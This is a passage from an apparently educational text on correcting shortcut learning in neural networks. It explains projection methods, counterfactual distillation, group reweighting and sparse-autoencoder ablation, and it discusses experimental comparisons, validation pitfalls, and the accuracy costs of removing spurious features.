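3. Replace each image's activity $a$ with

$$h(a) = a - v\,(v^\top a - v^\top z)$$

where $z$ is the average activity without the shortcut. Every image then has the same value along $v$, so later layers can't use $v$ to tell images apart.

4. If necessary, retrain the layers after the projection.

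Suppose the activity has two numbers, the first for the disease and the second for a hospital's colouring, and that $a = (3, 5)$ and $z = (1, 0.5)$. With the correct direction $v = (0, 1)$, the correction gives (3, 0.5), which removes the colouring and keeps the disease signal. If a poor sample leads to $v = (0.6, 0.8)$, the correction gives about (0.1, 1.2), which also removes almost all of the disease signal.

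A second version, RR-ClArC, retrains the network rather than editing its activity, and adds a penalty on the squared change in output along $v$. It applies the idea of Ross and colleagues to a direction inside the network instead of a set of pixels.

### Generating counterexamples

Counterfactual knowledge distillation, or CFKD, adds the images that the training data lack:

1. For each image, a generative model makes the smallest realistic change that reverses the network's decision.
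2. A teacher, who would normally be a human expert, says whether the true class has changed as well.
3. If it has not, the network has responded to something irrelevant. The altered image joins the training data with its original label.
4. The network trains on the enlarged dataset, and the process can start again.

For example, if making a watermark bolder changes the network's answer from "not smiling" to "smiling", the teacher will still see a face that isn't smiling. The new picture shows a bold watermark on an unsmiling face, a combination rare in the original data. The method doesn't require a record of which images contain the shortcut. It can also work when the shortcut and the label always coincide, whereas the other methods in this comparison may then have nothing to learn from.

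### Giving rare groups more weight

Two other methods do not use explanations of the model, but they require a group label for each training image, which records its class and whether it contains the shortcut. Group distributionally robust optimization, or Group DRO, tracks each group's error during training and gives more weight to groups where it has been high. It can also add a term proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$ to each group's error, where $n$ is the group's size, so the term for a group of 8 images is seven times as large as the term for a group of 392. A large network can still memorize 8 images without learning anything general, so the method also needs strong limits on the network's weights.

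Deep feature reweighting (DFR) assumes that the network has already learned the real signal but gives it too little weight in its last layer. It therefore keeps the rest of the network fixed and refits that layer on data with equal numbers of examples from every group. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) first transforms the network's internal activity to remove the part associated with the shortcut, then refits the last layer on the result. Without balancing the groups, this raised worst-group accuracy by 15.25% on pictures of birds with misleading backgrounds.

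### A comparison with eight counterexamples

Delzer and Bender compared these five methods on the five image datasets they had used to test SpRAy. Four of the datasets had a symmetric version, with a rare group in each class, and an asymmetric version, with a single rare group. They split each version's 1,000 images into 800 for training and 200 for validation, which left each rare group with 8 training images and 2 validation images. The fifth dataset, of ovarian follicles, had larger groups.

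The table shows results for three of the nine versions, with correct group labels. Each cell gives the average of the four groups' accuracies, then worst-group accuracy, in per cent.

| Method | Squares, symmetric (shortcut: background brightness) | Tumour tissue, asymmetric (shortcut: hospital's colouring) | Follicles (shortcut: size) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 51.1 / 1.8 | 75.4 / 42.1 | 72.5 / 48.1 |
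| DFR | 52.1 / 4.8 | 81.8 / 60.5 | 82.7 / 70.8 |
| Group DRO | 61.3 / 50.3 | 81.0 / 75.6 | 79.2 / 66.7 |
| P-ClArC | 78.6 / 37.3 | 81.5 / 65.3 | 76.6 / 66.7 |
| RR-ClArC | 79.6 / 53.6 | 75.1 / 54.9 | 79.8 / 66.7 |
| CFKD | 94.5 / 88.3 | 75.4 / 36.2 | 83.9 / 66.7 |

CFKD had the highest average accuracy on six of the nine versions and the second-highest on two more. On the remaining one, asymmetric tumour tissue from the Camelyon17 collection, it left average accuracy unchanged and lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%. The altered images, some with different cells and others with different colouring, looked plausible to Delzer and Bender, who could not find out what had gone wrong. Judging such images takes a pathologist, so a hospital without one could have the same difficulty.

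The best method for that dataset also depends on the measure. DFR, P-ClArC and Group DRO had almost the same average accuracy, but Group DRO's accuracy in the worst group was about 15 points higher than DFR's.

DFR barely changed the network for the squares. Its balanced set contained only 32 images, all from the original training data, and the network had already memorized them, so there were no errors for refitting to correct. DFR did much better on the follicles, where it had 93 images per group and the network still misclassified some of them.

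Several features of the comparison favour CFKD. Its teacher was a second network instead of a person, trained on balanced data that the other methods never received. DFR normally uses images held out of the original training, and Group DRO normally trains a network from scratch instead of repairing a finished one. Bender is also one of CFKD's developers. The researchers repaired only one network per dataset version, so differences of a few points could be due to chance, and all the networks were of the same type. The results still show that generating counterexamples can work very well when hardly any exist and a reliable teacher is available.

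In practice, group labels are rarely available. Delzer and Bender repeated the comparison using SpRAy's labels, which were often inaccurate for rare groups. CFKD doesn't use group labels, so its results stayed the same.

| Method | Squares, symmetric | Tumour tissue, asymmetric | Follicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFR | 52.1 / 5.0 | 77.5 / 57.5 | 76.1 / 66.7 |
| Group DRO | 64.2 / 49.0 | 77.0 / 38.6 | 73.5 / 59.3 |
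| P-ClArC | 76.1 / 39.7 | 76.5 / 32.2 | 78.3 / 66.7 |
| RR-ClArC | 86.8 / 75.2 | 75.8 / 34.7 | 68.8 / 45.8 |

With estimated labels, three of the four methods lowered accuracy on the worst group for tumour tissue below that of the uncorrected model. RR-ClArC did the same for the follicles and also lowered average accuracy. Yet some results improved with estimated labels, including RR-ClArC's on the squares, where the labels were nearly perfect. That improvement probably came from how the researchers had to choose among versions of each model, since better labels can't explain it.

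### Why two validation images are not enough

Each method has settings, such as the layer at which P-ClArC removes the shortcut. Delzer and Bender tried many combinations of settings for the ClArC methods and kept the version with the highest average group accuracy on the validation images. When a rare group has two validation images, its accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and classifying one of them differently changes the average of the four groups by 12.5 percentage points.

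Suppose one version of a model is right 80% of the time on a rare group and another is right 50% of the time. With two validation images, the better version has only a 56% chance of scoring higher. They tie 33% of the time, and the worse version wins 11% of the time. The problem is more serious when a search compares many versions. A version that is right half the time has a one-in-four chance of classifying both images correctly, so among 20 such versions, about five would get a perfect score by luck.

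In the experiments, validation scores did not reliably identify the settings that worked best on the test set. When Delzer and Bender used P-ClArC to correct a classifier of blond hair that relied on gender, validation accuracy was highest with the correction at layer 1, but test accuracy was highest with it at layer 6. For the follicles, computing the direction $v$ differently would have raised P-ClArC's test accuracy from 76.6% to 81.1%, but the worse method scored higher on the validation images. With estimated labels, RR-ClArC's validation scores for the follicles had no meaningful relationship to its test scores.

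A developer with two images per rare group can't reliably compare methods such as Group DRO and CFKD, just as they can't reliably compare settings. Methods with few settings have an advantage because they offer fewer chances to pick a version that did well by luck, which may be why Group DRO's improvements were fairly consistent.

Collecting more counterexamples for validation, meaning cases in which the shortcut predicts the wrong label, gives a more precise estimate of the model's accuracy on them. If the true accuracy is 80%, the standard error is 28 percentage points with two images and 4 with a hundred. If a project can label only a few more cases, counterexamples are the most valuable.

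### Removing parts of a language model's activity

In a language model, the shortcut may be a concept, such as gender, that isn't tied to any single word. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method called SHIFT for classifiers built on such models. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the model's internal activity as a combination of many components, only a few of which are active at a time. People can often recognize what a component responds to.

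In the standard example, a classifier predicts a person's profession from a short biography, and the training data link profession with gender. Attribution identifies the components that affect the classifier's output. A reviewer then inspects these components and sets the irrelevant ones to zero. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) gives the example of a detector of feminine pronouns. Correcting the model this way doesn't require balanced data, but the reviewer must recognize the shortcut among the components.

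Later work turned this into an automatic test of autoencoders. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of such tests, replaces the person with a procedure. As *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) explains, the procedure trains a classifier to predict the unwanted concept, uses attribution to find the components that matter most to it, and sets those to zero in the profession classifier. The score is

$$S = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}$$

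where $A_{\text{base}}$ is accuracy on balanced data before the removal, $A_{\text{abl}}$ is accuracy after it, and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on the intended concept. If these are 60%, 75% and 90%, the score is 0.5, so the removal has closed half of the gap.

The removal works better when the autoencoder separates the two concepts more cleanly. *Aligned Training* (2026) changes how the autoencoder is trained and reports higher scores than the standard method on Pythia 160M, a small language model, regardless of how many components are active at once. This is progress on removing a known shortcut, but it doesn't show that a person would find an unknown one, because the procedure is given gender labels from the start.

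Researchers have applied the same idea to images. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) zeroes components that are more active when the shortcut is present. The paper limits how much the other groups may lose to improve results for the worst group, which suggests that the components also carried information unrelated to the shortcut. Achara and colleagues used their maps of shortcut and task regions to alter a trained network's internal activity while it made predictions. Weakening the shortcut regions while strengthening the task regions generally reduced the gaps between subgroups without retraining.

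### What removal can cost

Removing a shortcut can make a model less accurate even if the remaining features fully determine the label. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, explain why with a small example. The label is $y = 2z_1 + 2z_2$, and the shortcut is $s = z_1 + \alpha z_2$. The only training example has $z_1 = 1$ and $z_2 = 0$, so $s = 1$ and $y = 2$. Many models fit this example perfectly, and training picks the one with the smallest sum of squared weights.

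Without the shortcut, that model is $2z_1$. It ignores $z_2$, which never varied in training. With the shortcut, the model is $z_1 + s$, because two weights of 1 have a smaller sum of squares than a single weight of 2. Substituting $s = z_1 + \alpha z_2$ gives $2z_1 + \alpha z_2$. The training example is the same whether $\alpha$ is 2 or −2, but the effect of removing the shortcut differs. If $\alpha$ is 2, the model with the shortcut is exactly right, so removing the shortcut increases the error. If $\alpha$ is −2, the model with the shortcut has twice the error on $z_2$ that the model without it has, so removing the shortcut helps.

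The effect also differs between groups. Khani and Liang trained networks on 1,000 photographs to predict whether a celebrity was wearing lipstick. Some of the networks also received an extra input that recorded whether the celebrity was wearing earrings.

| Group | Share of photographs | Accuracy with the entry | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
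| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| All | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

Overall accuracy fell by only one point, but it rose by 26 points for one group and fell by 11 for another. Whether that is a good trade depends on how harmful mistakes are in each group. In a second experiment, a model for detecting toxic comments could no longer use identity words such as "gay". Its accuracy rose by 19 points on harmless comments containing that word and fell by 40 points on toxic ones, so a moderator relying on it would wrongly delete fewer posts but miss more abuse.

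Removing one shortcut can make a model rely more on another. In another small example by Khani and Liang, a model gives one real feature and two shortcuts a weight of 2/3 each. Removing one shortcut raises the other's weight to 1. The effect was weaker in the photographs. When the researchers removed an entry for hair colour and kept the one for earrings, accuracy for people with earrings but no lipstick fell from 37.0% to 33.3%.

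These losses come largely from having too little data to learn the real signal, and on a set of paired digits they shrank as the training set grew. Unlabelled data can also help. Khani and Liang used the original model to label 50,000 further photographs, then trained a new model without the earrings entry on both the original and the added photographs. Its overall accuracy was 83.2%, close to the original's 83.5%, and changing the entry could no longer affect its predictions. However, earrings were still visible in the photographs, so the new model may still have used them.

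### Checking the repair

The attribution that guided a repair is a poor test of it, because the repair may have changed the attribution without changing the model's reliance on the shortcut. In the training images used by Ross and colleagues, for example, each digit had a grey square of its own shade, 25 levels away from the next. A network's output could stay constant around each of the ten shades and jump only between them. Its gradient on the marked pixels would then be zero for every training image, so it would avoid the penalty and have a clean attribution map while still identifying the digit from the square. Test images with randomly shaded squares would expose such a network. The corrected network did well on these images, which is much stronger evidence that it no longer relied on the squares than a clean map would have been.

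Similarly, an asthma curve that someone flattened by editing the shape function doesn't show whether other features still carry the effect of extra care. For CFKD, developers can track how often the teacher agrees that an altered image has changed class, but this wouldn't reveal the teacher's own mistakes.

A better check uses cases that played no part in the repair, including enough in which the shortcut suggests the wrong answer. The developer changes the shortcut in these cases and measures how much the output changes, then reports accuracy for each group before and after the correction. Searching the corrected model for new shortcuts is a separate task, and a different attribution method or data from another site may reveal what the first method missed. The developer should also avoid using the final test data to choose settings, or the search will also select versions that score well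 on that data by chance.

For a surrogate such as asthma, even this is difficult. Reversing the asthma entry confirms that the edited model ignores it, but the correct risk can't be estimated from the old records. Estimating it would require data from patients whose care did not depend on their asthma, or records detailed enough to adjust for treatment. Without such data, the choice of a value depends on which error is worse. The physician who edited a sepsis model with GAM Changer preferred false alarms to missed cases and raised the predicted risk wherever the curve dipped without a physiological reason. Wang and colleagues note that the opposite preference could apply in prostate cancer screening, where false alarms do more harm.
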